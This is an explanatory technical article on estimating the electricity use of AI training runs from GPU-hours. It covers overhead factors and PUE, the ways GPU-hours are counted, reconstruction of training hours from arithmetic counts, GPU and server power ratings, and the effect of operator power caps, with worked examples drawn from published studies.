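# Estimating the Electricity Use of AI Training Clusters from GPU-Hours

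## From GPU-hours to kilowatt-hours

Training an AI model involves running an enormous number of simple calculations on specialised processors, often thousands of them, for weeks or months. Most of these processors are graphics processing units (GPUs). Developers rarely publish how much electricity a training run used, but they more often publish its GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one GPU in use for one hour, so eight GPUs training for ten hours make 80 GPU-hours. Some published counts also include GPUs that were reserved but idle. Outsiders estimate the energy used by multiplying the GPU-hours by the power of the chip, and then by factors that account for everything else around the chip that draws power. The arithmetic is simple, but choosing the numbers to put into it is harder.

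Outsiders estimate electricity use from GPU-hours because they seldom have meter readings. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why readings are scarce. Companies keep their power data private because running these facilities efficiently has become a competitive advantage, and readings usually can't be recovered months or years after a run. Records of GPU-hours survive because cloud providers bill training customers by the number of chips and the hours of use. López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, had the internal logs of 3,534 training runs behind Moshi, a speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai, but still had to estimate the electricity because nobody could retrieve power measurements afterwards. Most research on training footprints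 also relies on estimates made after the fact, according to *The environmental impact of ICT* (Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, 2026), which describes the work as a kind of reverse engineering.

Several groups rely on these estimates. Economists include electricity, along with chips and staff, when they model the cost of a training run. Analysts preparing environmental reports multiply the kilowatt-hours by the carbon intensity of the local grid to get emissions. Developers do this too. Newkirk and colleagues note that Meta estimates the carbon footprint of its Llama models from GPU-hours and the chip's power rating. Grid planners want to know how large a connection a site will need. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, forecasts that the largest individual training runs will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts in 2030, up from somewhat over 100 megawatts.

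### Power, energy and the levels of a data centre

Power is the rate at which a device uses energy, measured in watts. Energy is power added up over time. A GPU that draws 700 watts for one hour uses 700 watt-hours, or 0.7 kilowatt-hours (kWh). A thousand kilowatt-hours make a megawatt-hour (MWh), and a thousand megawatt-hours make a gigawatt-hour (GWh). Grid planners need to know power, while electricity bills and emissions depend on energy. Specialists sometimes confuse the two. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) uses the phrase "kilowatts of energy" and calls a quantity "total power" though its formula gives the result in kilowatt-hours.

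GPUs account for only part of the electricity used to run a training cluster. Each server holds several GPUs along with ordinary processors (CPUs), memory, network cards, drives and fans. NVIDIA's DGX H100 server, for example, has eight GPUs rated at 700 watts each, or 5.6 kilowatts in total, but the whole server is rated at a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts. A cluster consists of servers that work together, the switches that connect them, and separate machines for storage and management. The data centre that houses the cluster uses more electricity for cooling and lighting, and loses some when it converts and distributes power.

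Epoch AI has estimated power draw at each of these levels for data centres built around NVIDIA's newer GB200 systems, at peak operation. For each watt that the GPUs draw, the servers draw 1.53 watts, all computing equipment together 1.74, and the whole building 2.44. The GPUs account for about 41% of the total. Epoch AI took most inputs from specifications and reference designs, and cautions that real sites may differ, especially in cooling, but counting only GPU power would still miss a large part of the consumption.

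### The two forms of the estimate

The product form multiplies its way outwards from the chip:

**E = GPU-hours × rated power × power fraction × server overhead factor × cluster overhead factor × PUE**

If rated power is in kilowatts, E is in kilowatt-hours. Rated power, which manufacturers call thermal design power (TDP), is the chip's sustained power limit. The power fraction is the GPU's average power divided by its rated power. The server overhead factor is the power of the whole server divided by the power of its GPUs. The cluster overhead factor is the power of all computing equipment divided by the power of the GPU servers. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the total energy of the data centre divided by the energy delivered to its computing equipment.

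The denominator of each ratio after the first is the numerator of the one before it. Rated power cancels with the denominator of the power fraction, GPU power cancels with the denominator of the server overhead factor, and so on, until only the power of the whole facility remains. The terms cancel only if they cover the same equipment. An estimator who uses a server factor that already includes network switches, and then applies a cluster factor, counts the switches twice.

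Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is the useful arithmetic a chip does per second divided by its peak arithmetic rate. The conversion from GPU-hours to kilowatt-hours does not use MFU, because a chip can draw nearly full power while its MFU is low.

The component form starts from the server and adds up its parts:

**E = servers × hours × (GPU power + CPU power + memory power + power of other parts) × cluster overhead factor × PUE**

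López-Rauhut and colleagues, for example, multiply the GPUs' rated power by a utilisation factor, apply a separate, low utilisation factor to the CPUs, and assume that the memory, fans, drives and network cards draw constant power. They then add the overheads of the cluster and the building.

This hypothetical example uses both forms. Suppose 1,000 GPUs, each rated at 700 watts, train without interruption for 30 days. Each GPU runs for 720 hours, for a total of 720,000 GPU-hours in use. The factors below are round numbers for illustration.

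| Quantity | Multiply by | Energy so far (MWh) |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs at rated power | 720,000 h × 0.7 kW | 504 |
| GPUs at actual average power | power fraction 0.9 | 454 |
| Whole servers | server overhead 1.5 | 680 |
| All computing equipment | cluster overhead 1.1 | 748 |
| Whole data centre | PUE 1.2 | 898 |

The final figure is 78% above the rated energy of the GPUs, even though the GPUs averaged less than their full rated power. The table's 680 MWh can also be calculated from the server components. At eight GPUs per server, there are 125 servers, and the GPUs in each draw 5,040 watts. If the CPUs, memory and remaining parts draw another 2,520 watts, each server draws 7,560 watts, and 125 servers use 680 MWh over 720 hours.

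The two forms give different results when the load changes. If the GPUs work less hard and the power fraction falls to 0.6, GPU power per server drops to 3,360 watts, and the product form with its fixed factor of 1.5 gives 5,040 watts for the server. But if the fans, memory and network cards still draw 2,520 watts, the server actually draws 5,880 watts, about 17% more. A server overhead factor is therefore reliable only near the load at which it was measured. The component form avoids that problem but requires a separate power figure for every part, which outsiders often have to guess.

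A formula for peak power cannot replace a formula for energy. Epoch AI estimates the peak demand of GPU clusters by multiplying the chip's power rating by the number of chips, by 1.82 for the other hardware, and by PUE. The formula leaves out hours and the power fraction, which suits its purpose because a grid connection has to carry the peak. For the same 1,000 GPUs, with a PUE of 1.2, it gives 1.53 megawatts. Their average power in the worked case is 1.25 megawatts (898 MWh over 720 hours), so multiplying the peak figure by the hours would overstate the energy by more than a fifth.

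### How the method developed

Strubell and colleagues used the component form as early as 2019 to estimate the energy needed to train language models. They trained several models for up to a day each, sampled GPU and CPU power with the manufacturers' monitoring tools, and took total training times from the original papers. Their formula adds the average power of CPUs, memory and GPUs, then multiplies the sum by hours and by a PUE of 1.58, the global average for 2018. For the language model BERT, trained on 64 GPUs for 79 hours, they estimated a combined draw of about 12 kilowatts and energy use of 1,507 kWh. The sum leaves out fans, drives, network cards and everything at cluster level. *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks* (2025) still uses the same three components and a PUE of 1.58, which was also the reported average for 2023.

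Later that year, Lacoste, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) published *Quantifying the Carbon Emissions of Machine Learning*, which presented an online calculator that requires no power measurements. Users enter the type of GPU, the training time and the location of the server, and the calculator takes the remaining values from public data. Lacoste and colleagues acknowledged "a large margin of error" because organisations disclose so little.

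*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) calculates electricity use from four terms: hours, number of processors, average power per processor, and PUE. The average power per processor is measured at the system level, so it already includes memory, network interface, fans and host CPU. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) explicitly counts all server components as part of the "processor". A chip's power rating excludes these other components, so using it in the same formula gives a different quantity.

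Their entry for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, is easy to check. Training took 10,000 NVIDIA V100 GPUs 14.8 days, or 3.55 million GPU-hours. At a measured 330 watts per GPU and a PUE of 1.10, that comes to 1,289 MWh. Patterson and colleagues report 1,287 MWh, and the difference is due to rounding. The V100 is rated at 300 watts, so the power fraction times the server overhead factor is 1.1 here. The chips did arithmetic at only about 20% of their peak rate, and using that 20% as the power fraction would give 60 watts per GPU.

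Patterson and colleagues also showed that a retrospective estimate can be badly wrong. Strubell and colleagues had estimated that one automated search for a better model design used 656 MWh, roughly 88 times the 7.5 MWh in Google's records. More efficient chips and data centres explain part of the difference. The larger part, a factor of 18.7, arose because Strubell and colleagues assumed the search used full-size tasks when it used small stand-in ones, a mistake that more accurate power figures would not have revealed.

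The most general version is that of Lannelongue, Grealey and Inouye (2021), in *Green Algorithms*, who wanted a method for any computation, from particle physics to weather forecasting:

**E = t × (n_c × P_c × u_c + n_m × P_m) × PUE × 0.001**

Here t is the running time in hours, n_c the number of processor cores, P_c the power per core in watts, u_c a usage factor between 0 and 1, n_m the gigabytes of memory available, and P_m the power per gigabyte, set at 0.3725 watts. The last number in the formula converts watts to kilowatts. When the usage factor is unknown, it is set to 1. The formula omits the motherboard and storage as negligible, which is reasonable for many scientific jobs but doubtful for AI servers, where López-Rauhut and colleagues found that parts such as fans and network cards contribute significantly to power use.

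The usage factor may also already include CPU and memory power. For BERT, Lannelongue and colleagues use 62.7%, which matches the 12 kilowatts given by Strubell and colleagues divided by the combined rating of 64 chips at 300 watts each. If the factor was calculated this way, adding a separate memory term would count memory twice.

Patterson and colleagues compared two such calculators with their own emissions figures. The calculator of Lacoste and colleagues gave between 0.53 and 1.64 times those figures, with a geometric mean of 0.92. Green Algorithms gave between 0.91 and 2.42 times, with a mean of 1.48. Part of the scatter comes from the carbon intensity of the grid, so the errors in energy alone could be smaller or larger.

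### Two short forms in recent use

Recent papers often drop some of the factors. Thomassen (2026), in *Mapping the Schedule × Bit-Width Boundary in Sub-100M Quantisation-Aware Training*, trained 1,345 small language models on a supercomputer in Barcelona and estimated the electricity in an appendix as 2,020 GPU-hours × 0.6 kilowatts × 1.30 × 1.08, or about 1.7 MWh. The 0.6 kilowatts combines rated power and power fraction, as it is 86% of the H100's 700 watts. The 1.30 accounts for CPUs, memory and networking, and the 1.08 is the PUE that the supercomputer's designers aimed for. There is no separate term for storage and management machines. The listed parts of the project add up to 1,910 GPU-hours rather than 2,020, which would lower the result by about 5%. Thomassen treats the calculation as a stopgap and recommends that follow-up work use energy readings for each job, which the supercomputer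 can record directly.

Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use an even simpler formula, GPU-hours × average GPU power × PUE, which leaves out the rest of the server and the cluster. For DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model from 2024, they multiply 2.79 million GPU-hours by 350 watts and a PUE of 1.1 to get 1.07 GWh. Also multiplying by the illustrative overheads of 1.5 and 1.1 from the worked case would give 1.77 GWh.

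The 350-watt figure is also questionable. It is half the chip's rating, but Raza and colleagues give 60 to 80% as typical, which would raise their result to between 1.29 and 1.72 GWh before any overheads. They justify the lower figure by the model's sparse design, which activates only some of its parameters for each piece of text. Measurements by Patterson and colleagues give that argument limited support. Google chips of the same type drew 245 and 288 watts each when training two sparse models, and 289 and 310 watts when training two conventional ones. A sparse design reduces the arithmetic for each piece of text, and so the GPU-hours a given training run needs, but the chips may draw almost as much power during those hours.

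## Which GPU-hours are counted

The energy estimate is proportional to the number of GPU-hours, so if the count is 10% too high, the estimate is too. Two accurate counts for the same project can differ more than twentyfold if one covers only the final training run and the other also covers all the work that led to it.

### Reserved, running and useful hours

A project's GPU-hours are the sum over all its jobs, but the total depends on when counting starts and stops for each job. Reserved hours run from when a developer gets exclusive use of the GPUs until it gives them back, whether or not anything is running. Running hours cover only the time when a job occupies the GPUs, including start-up, saving and work later lost in a crash. Useful hours cover only the training steps whose results are kept in the finished model.

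Suppose the developer in the earlier worked case had reserved its 1,000 GPUs for 40 days. Jobs ran on them for 33 days, but three days of that work were lost because training had to resume from the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's state) after crashes. The developer could truthfully report 960,000 reserved hours, 792,000 running hours or 720,000 useful hours. Occupancy, the share of the cluster that is running jobs, averaged 82.5% over the reservation.

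Any of these counts works in the energy formula if the power fraction is averaged over the same hours. GPUs draw much less power when idle than when training, so multiplying reserved hours by the power measured during training overestimates the energy used. Multiplying useful hours by that power underestimates it, because the GPUs also drew power during the three lost days.

A log of running hours includes the time that some GPUs spend idle during a run. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) traces the energy that went into Olmo 3, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. During reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, one group of GPUs generated practice answers and another group updated the model from them. The updating GPUs spent about 75% of the time waiting and drew 130 to 220 watts each, compared with roughly 600 watts for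 the generating GPUs.

The energy used per GPU-hour differs between training stages. By Morrison and colleagues' figures, training the shared base of the larger Olmo 3 model used about 1.35 kWh per GPU-hour at the data-centre level, while the final tuning of its instruction-following version used about 0.79 kWh.

Even the word "GPU" can be ambiguous. The same team generated training data on AMD's MI250X, a chip that combines two processors in one package. They count each processor as a separate GPU drawing 200 watts, which gives 4.87 million GPU-hours. Counting whole chips would halve the hours and double the watts per GPU. Combining the hours from one convention with the power from the other makes the energy estimate wrong by a factor of two.

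### What a published count leaves out

When a developer publishes a single GPU-hour figure for a model, it usually covers the final training run. It may leave out the small experiments used to choose the design, failed runs, later tuning stages, testing, and time when reserved GPUs were idle. Few developers list what they excluded.

The Swiss project Apertus is an exception. In *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) extended two existing language models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, to handle images and audio. Their logs of the main training phases add up to about 2 million GPU-hours. They state that this total excludes post-training, evaluation, ablations (runs that change or remove one component to measure its effect), idle reservation time and some phases they did not tabulate. The supercomputing centre allocated 9 million GPU-hours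 to the whole project. At the same assumed power per GPU, the logged hours come to 1.1 GWh and the allocated hours to 5 GWh.

The project shared its reservation with related work, and the final training continued from existing models, so the ratio of 2 to 9 is not the share of the work that went into final training. Neither count for the new version includes the original pretraining of those models, which Xu and colleagues put at roughly 5 GWh. An estimate of the energy embodied in the released model should include that pretraining, but an estimate of the energy used for the upgrade should not.

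Other developers have estimated GPU-hours by multiplying the number of GPUs by the length of the development period. *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's paper on its first Llama models, reports that developing them took 2,048 GPUs for about five months. That is about 7.5 million GPU-hours if the GPUs were in use or reserved throughout. This method includes failed runs and restarts even if nobody logged them, but it also counts idle GPUs as busy.

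### How much of a project the final run accounts for

The most detailed breakdown comes from Moshi, the speech model whose logs López-Rauhut and colleagues analysed. The 3,534 logged runs cover its newer parts, and Kyutai supplied separate totals for the text model at its core. Together they come to 3.26 million GPU-hours, divided as follows:

| Purpose | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Design, development and tuning | 71% |
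| Debugging and failed runs | almost 14% |
| Ablations and safety analyses | 11% |
| Final training | under 4% |

Counting only the final runs would give fewer than about 130,000 GPU-hours and miss more than 96% of the total. The ablations and safety analyses alone used about three times as much compute as final training, and most of them came after the final model was finished.

A developer that logged only its longest runs would still record most of the GPU-hours, although it would understate the number of failures. Among the logged runs, 13% account for 89% of the compute, and 19 runs account for 30%. Kyutai discarded 1,472 runs as failures, or 42% of the total, but stopped most of them early, so they used only about a tenth of the compute.

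Testing also takes up time within training runs. Excluding the text model, 90% of the compute went into training proper, 2.8% into regular checks on held-out data, and 7.2% into fuller evaluation, including samples for people to judge. Running hours include all of this, while a count calculated from the arithmetic of training leaves out the testing.

Even these records are incomplete. López-Rauhut and colleagues leave out some extra servers that Kyutai rented for three months. They also leave out idle servers, because they assume the cloud provider gave them to other customers.

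Other projects report much larger shares for final training:

| Project | Final training's share | What the share measures |
|---|---|---|
| Moshi | under 4% | Compute for all parts of the model |
| Olmo 3 (2026 study) | 18% | GPU-hours, without data generation |
| BLOOM | 31% | Compute on the cluster that ran the final training |
| BLOOM | about 37% | Emissions |
| OLMo (2025 study) | about two thirds | Environmental impact |

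BLOOM is an open multilingual model from 2022 with 176 billion parameters. The 31% figure comes from a study of its carbon footprint that López-Rauhut and colleagues cite, and it covers only part of the project. *BLOOM* (2022), the model's paper, gives the 37% figure and attributes the rest to intermediate training runs, evaluation and other processes.

Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) found in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* that development of the earlier OLMo models had about 50% of the impact of training, or about a third of the combined total. The 2026 study instead describes this result as development taking about 50% of total compute. Based on the original abstract's wording, development's share rose from about a third to 82% between the two studies, a steeper increase than the later paper describes.

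Part of the increase comes from a longer training process, in which each stage needed its own experiments. Olmo 3 went through general pretraining, further training on selected data, an extension to longer texts, and several rounds of post-training that taught it to follow instructions or reason. Development took 68.5% of the GPU-hours in pretraining, where the final runs were large. It took more than 91% in every post-training stage because the final runs were small and the team tried many versions first.

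Final training also takes a smaller share of compute when the model is more novel. Developers of text models can use years of published results and test ideas on small versions, while Kyutai had to do more of its exploration of speech at full scale. In Moshi, final training took 15.5% of the compute for the conventional text model, close to the 18% for Olmo 3, but only 3.9% for the pretraining of the main speech model and 0.9% for the component that converts sound into tokens.

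The count also depends on which work is assigned to a project. López-Rauhut and colleagues argue that Kyutai, as a new laboratory, had no earlier projects to build on, so its logs included exploratory work that an established laboratory might have counted under a previous model. The logs also cover debugging and other work that earlier studies often left out. Olmo 3's 18% is 1.49 million final hours out of 8.34 million. Adding the 4.87 million hours of data generation to the total would lower it to 11%, although an hour on the AMD processors used for that work is not equivalent to an hour on the NVIDIA GPUs that trained the models.

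These cases imply multipliers from 1.5 to more than 25, so there is no standard multiplier for getting from the final run to the whole project. Morrison and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that final runs take 10 to 23% of research and development compute spending at three large AI companies. Their own 18% falls within that range, but the Epoch AI figures measure company-wide spending rather than the hours behind one model. For an outside estimate of a text model, a multiplier of about 5 is a reasonable scenario, and the result should appear separately from the energy of the final run.

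### Reconstructing missing hours

Often there is no count at all. Wang, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Hugging Carbon*, examined 5,227 widely downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found training times for only 179 of them. When the hours are missing, an estimator can work backwards from the amount of arithmetic:

**GPU-hours = (6 × parameters × tokens) ÷ (peak rate × MFU × 3,600)**

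Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it trains on. Making a prediction takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, for a total of about six operations per parameter per token. The peak rate is in operations per second, and 3,600 converts seconds to hours. MFU is needed here because it determines how long the work takes, though it is not used in the conversion to kilowatt-hours.

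Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta released in 2024, provides a test because Meta reported its hours. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens using NVIDIA H100 GPUs, which have a peak rate of 989 trillion operations per second:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion | 3.79 × 10²⁵ operations |
| At the peak rate | 10.6 million GPU-hours |
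| At an MFU of 40% | 26.6 million GPU-hours |
| Reported by Meta | 30.84 million GPU-hours |

The reported figure is 16% higher than the reconstructed one, and the total alone is not enough to tell which of three explanations is right. MFU may have been lower than assumed, since an average of 34.5% over all the reported hours would account for the difference. Training may have required more operations than estimated. Wang and colleagues note that the multiplier of 6 typically ranges from 5 to 8 across models, and a value just under 7 would reproduce Meta's hours. The GPUs may also have spent time on restarts, saving and other work that did not advance the training.

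*Hugging Carbon* accounts for time lost to restarts, debugging and warm-up by multiplying the reconstructed hours by a "time amplification factor" of at least 1. Wang and colleagues publish no value for this factor, only a typical uncertainty of 10 to 20%. If the true MFU during Llama's training was 40% and the multiplier of 6 is right, the factor for that run was 1.16.

Wang and colleagues also describe the factor as covering communication between chips and inefficiency from splitting the work among them. A measured MFU already reflects those losses, so including them in the factor would count them twice. Their general formula applies the same efficiency to GPU power and to training speed, so the efficiency cancels out, as if a chip doing half the arithmetic drew half the power. The more detailed method in their appendix avoids this problem by using a fixed average power for each type of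 chip.

Apertus makes it possible to calculate the factor from records, because Xu and colleagues published both the training speed and the elapsed time of each phase. Dividing the tokens by the speed gives the hours that uninterrupted training would have taken:

| Model | Hours at the sustained speed | Logged hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 220,000 | 225,000 | 1.02 |
| 70 billion parameters | 1.01 million | 1.50 million | 1.48 |

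These figures cover the three main stages of each model and leave out the later extension to longer texts. The two models trained on the same supercomputer, but the larger one used twice as many GPUs and ran in 101 separate segments, compared with 35 for the smaller. A new segment began after a scheduling window ended or a failure stopped the run. Xu and colleagues attribute the lost time to start-up, loading and saving checkpoints, and stalls before failures. The ratios are approximate because each published speed is an average over only the longest segment of a phase. Even so, an allowance of 10 to 20% would probably be too high for some runs and far too low for others. Applying the ratios to the Llama reconstruction would give between 27 and 39 million GPU-hours.

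The multiplier of 6 becomes unreliable when a model trains on very long texts. Language models compare each token with the ones before it, and this part of the arithmetic grows with the length of the text. When Xu and colleagues extended the smaller Apertus model to texts of 262,144 tokens, its speed fell from 5,438 tokens per second per GPU to 712, so each token took 7.6 times as many GPU-hours. A factor of about 1.6 came from the GPUs doing less arithmetic per second. The remaining factor of 4.6 came from extra arithmetic per token, which a fixed multiplier leaves out. The long-text phase was short, so the effect on the whole run was modest.

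For sparse models, Wang and colleagues count only the parameters active for each token, then multiply by 1.5 to allow for the overhead of directing tokens to the right parts of the model. They cite measurements by Meta in which GPUs sustained 160 trillion operations per second on a conventional model and 115 trillion on a sparse one, a ratio of 1.39.

Reconstruction becomes much less accurate as more inputs go missing. Wang and colleagues took models with good records, hid the exact hardware and training time, and predicted emissions from the number of operations, the type of GPU and the local grid. The median error was 57%, and it rose to 99% when they also hid the number of operations and kept only the number of parameters. They call the first set of estimates "highly stable", but a 57% error is larger than most disagreements about power or cooling.

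An emissions estimate can be close to the disclosed figure even if the GPU-hours are wrong, because errors in hours, power, overheads and the carbon intensity of the grid can offset one another. For Llama 3.1 405B, *Hugging Carbon* gives 8,176 tonnes of carbon dioxide, 8% below the disclosed 8,930. Yet its assumed 45% efficiency for H100s would give 23.7 million GPU-hours, 23% below Meta's figure.

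Reconstruction also recovers only the run that produced the finished model, because the sizes of the model and its training data don't show how many other versions the developer tried. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) infers missing training times from the number of operations and leaves out development runs, though it notes that these can account for at least half of the total footprint.

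## Rated power of chips, servers and racks

An estimator usually starts with the manufacturer's power rating. NVIDIA defines thermal design power as a level "used for thermal and infrastructure planning" and adds that it is "not a prediction of observed workload power". For a GPU rated at 700 watts, a data centre should be able to supply 700 watts and remove the same amount of heat for as long as a job lasts.

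The rating doesn't give the average power draw, which depends on the job, and draw can briefly exceed the rating. NVIDIA's power management software adjusts GPU limits every few seconds, while the hardware and electrical protection handle millisecond spikes. These spikes matter for choosing circuit breakers but add little energy. If a 700-watt GPU jumped to 1,000 watts for ten milliseconds every second, its average power would rise by 3 watts.

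### Current ratings

The table gives NVIDIA's figures for three generations of hardware: Hopper (H100), Blackwell (B200 and GB200) and Rubin, the newest on sale. The last column shows each figure divided by the number of GPUs.

| Product | Unit | Power figure | Watts per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM | One GPU | 700 W | 700 |
| B200 | One GPU | Up to 1,000 W | 1,000 |
| Rubin | One GPU | 1,800 W (planning assumption) | 1,800 |
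| DGX H100 | Server, 8 GPUs | 10.2 kW | 1,275 |
| DGX B200 | Server, 8 GPUs | About 14.3 kW | 1,790 |
| DGX Rubin NVL8 | Server, 8 GPUs | About 24 kW | 3,000 |
| GB200 NVL72 | Rack, 72 GPUs | 125 kW (set aside in a test) | 1,740 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Rack, 72 GPUs | 227 kW (highest setting) | 3,150 |

A chip's rated power covers only the GPU and the memory in its package. NVIDIA's *HGX B200 PCF Summary* lists the B200's maximum power as "configurable up to 1000 W", so some B200s may run at a lower limit. The Rubin figure of 1,800 watts per GPU is less certain because it comes from performance comparisons in NVIDIA's June 2026 datasheet, which marks its specifications as preliminary.

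A server's rated power covers all the components inside it. NVIDIA rates the DGX B200 at 14.3 kilowatts, which includes eight GPUs, the switch chips that connect them, two CPUs, memory and network cards. According to NVIDIA's user guide, the same server has six power supplies of 3.3 kilowatts each. Together they could deliver 19.8 kilowatts, which probably includes a margin in case one fails. Using this capacity as the server's rated power would make the estimate 38% too high from the start.

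Servers from other manufacturers can have different power ratings even with the same GPUs, because NVIDIA sells eight B200s on a board called HGX and the server maker adds the CPUs, cooling and other parts. NVIDIA's own complete machines are called DGX.

NVIDIA's *DGX Rubin NVL8* page lists about 24 kilowatts for its newest server, which has eight GPUs and two Intel CPUs. Power shelves elsewhere in the rack supply the server with direct current through a shared metal bar, according to NVIDIA's *Key Components of DGX SuperPOD*. The building's alternating current is therefore converted outside the server, rather than inside it as in a DGX B200, and the 24 kilowatts may not include the conversion losses.

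Racks of H100 servers have no single rating. NVIDIA's *Electrical Specifications* gives four DGX H100 servers as the typical number per rack, for a total of 40.8 kilowatts before any switches. NVIDIA sells the newer NVL72 systems as complete racks. A GB200 rack contains processor trays, trays of switches that link the GPUs, power shelves and Ethernet switches (NVIDIA, 2025). An estimate based on the rated power of such a rack already includes these switches, so the cluster overhead factor should not count them again.

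The two rack figures in the table are not directly comparable. The 227 kilowatts for Vera Rubin applies to "MaxP", the highest GPU power setting, which engineers use to design each rack's wiring and cooling. A lower setting, "MaxQ", gives the most performance per watt. The 125 kilowatts for GB200 is the power NVIDIA set aside for each rack in a test of inference, the running of finished models. In the same test, NVIDIA set aside 136 kilowatts for a Vera Rubin rack, 40% below the MaxP figure. The chip's 1,800 watts may not be comparable with the 227 kilowatts either, because the datasheet doesn't list it as a MaxP figure.

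### One name, several ratings

NVIDIA sells some GPUs in two physical forms under the same name. SXM modules mount directly on a server board and have fast links to their neighbours. PCIe cards plug into a standard slot and usually have lower power limits. *This Is Taking Too Long* (Krupp, Banwari and colleagues, 2026) lists the H100 at 700 watts as a module and 400 watts as a card, and the older A100 at 400 and 250 watts. One million H100-hours at rated power could therefore mean 700 or 400 MWh, depending on the form.

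Published estimates use different power ratings for the H800, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market under American export rules. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) lists it at 700 watts. Raza and colleagues list it at 350 watts in their table of hardware ratings, but in their worked example for DeepSeek-V3 they rate it at 700 watts and multiply by an assumed utilisation of 50% to get 350 watts.

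The 350 watts in the table is probably that average, entered in the wrong column. Raza and colleagues also calculate DeepSeek's emissions at utilisations of 40% and 70%, and only a rating of 700 watts reproduces both results. The 350 watts could also be the rating of a PCIe card, but DeepSeek-V3 probably didn't train on PCIe cards. It has 671 billion parameters, far too many for one GPU, so its training depended on fast links between GPUs, which makes the SXM module more likely. The 700-watt rating is the better assumption, although neither paper identifies the form DeepSeek used.

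The hours are less doubtful, since Raza and colleagues take them from DeepSeek's own technical report. With the same hours and PUE as in their estimate, the choice of power figure has this effect:

| Average power per GPU | How an estimator might arrive at it | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 700 W | Full rating of the module | 2.15 GWh |
| 350 W | Half of 700 W, or all of 350 W | 1.07 GWh |
| 175 W | Half of 350 W | 0.54 GWh |

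The mistake in the last row is easy to make. Someone who took 350 watts from the hardware table as the rated power, and then applied the 50% utilisation from the worked example, would halve the power twice.

### Modules that combine a CPU and a GPU

NVIDIA's GH200 "superchip" joins a Grace CPU and a Hopper GPU in one module. A power limit for the module covers both processors, so it is not a rating for the GPU alone. The later Vera Rubin superchip has one CPU and two GPUs.

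Suppose a module has one CPU and one GPU with a shared limit of 1,000 watts, and the GPU alone would be rated at 700 watts. The server overhead factor of 1.5 from the earlier worked case already includes CPUs, so multiplying the GPU's 700 watts by it gives 1,050 watts per GPU at full load. Using the module's 1,000 watts instead counts the CPU twice and gives 1,500 watts, which is 43% too high. The opposite mistake is to use 700 watts in the component form without adding the CPU.

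The power fraction also depends on which rating or limit it is measured against. If the GPU in this module draws 600 watts, it uses 86% of its own 700-watt rating but 60% of the module's limit. Either percentage gives the correct power when multiplied by the figure it was based on, but applying the 60% to the GPU's rating would give only 420 watts.

Published power figures don't always make clear whether they cover the GPU alone or also the CPU packaged with it. In its Rubin datasheet, NVIDIA compares the new chips with GH200 systems at "700 Watts/GPU", without specifying whether that includes the Grace CPU. Vera Rubin racks also shift power between CPUs, GPUs and switches during a job as demand changes. For such systems it is safer to start from a figure for the module or the rack and add server overhead only for the parts it doesn't cover.

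As with AMD's MI250X, the number of hours logged also depends on the unit counted. Counting Vera Rubin superchips gives half as many hours as counting their GPUs.

### Power caps set by the operator

Operators can set a GPU's power limit below its rated power, either with a command on the server or through the server's management chip. They do this to fit more GPUs into a fixed power supply, to reduce heat, or to cut demand when the grid is short of electricity. The lower limit slows the GPU and makes the job take longer only if the job would otherwise draw more power than the limit allows.

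How much a power cap lengthens training depends on the job. Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training* with 131 training runs on NVIDIA H200 GPUs. The team works at Emerald AI, which develops ways for data centres to adjust their power use to the grid. They took 25 training jobs, each with a fixed model, task and number of GPUs (8, 16 or 32), and repeated each one under different caps between 200 watts and the full 700. Some jobs trained a model in the ordinary way, and others fine-tuned one, adapting it with a small set of added parameters.

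For each cap, the team divided the percentage fall in GPU power by the percentage fall in throughput (tokens processed per second). The average of these ratios is the job's "Power Flexibility Index". A 30% cut in power reduces throughput by 30% at an index of 1 and by 15% at an index of 2.

All 25 jobs scored above 1, which means that in each job, throughput fell by a smaller proportion than power on average. The lowest score was 1.10, for fine-tuning a conventional 70-billion-parameter model, and the highest was 2.67, for fine-tuning a small sparse model. The median was 1.27 for conventional models, 1.43 for pretraining sparse models and 2.10 for fine-tuning sparse models.

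Colangelo and colleagues attribute the differences to how the H200 enforces a cap, which is by lowering the clock speed of the arithmetic units and leaving the memory at almost full speed. A job that spends much of its time moving data in and out of memory therefore slows down little, while one limited by arithmetic slows down more. A smaller set of 34 runs on H100s gave similar scores, with no job differing by more than 0.16.

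A slower run lasts longer, which offsets part of the saving. If a cap cuts power by a fraction *p* and the index is *I*, then:

**energy with the cap ÷ energy without it = (1 − p) ÷ (1 − p/I)**

The next table applies this to a 30% cut in GPU power. Its last column covers the whole server, using the earlier worked case, in which the eight GPUs draw 5,040 watts before the cut and everything else draws a constant 2,520 watts.

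| Job | Index | Run length | GPU energy | Server energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 1.10 | +38% | −4% | +10% |
| Conventional model, median | 1.27 | +31% | −8% | +5% |
| Sparse pretraining, median | 1.43 | +27% | −11% | +1% |
| Sparse fine-tuning, median | 2.10 | +17% | −18% | −7% |
| Highest score | 2.67 | +13% | −21% | −10% |

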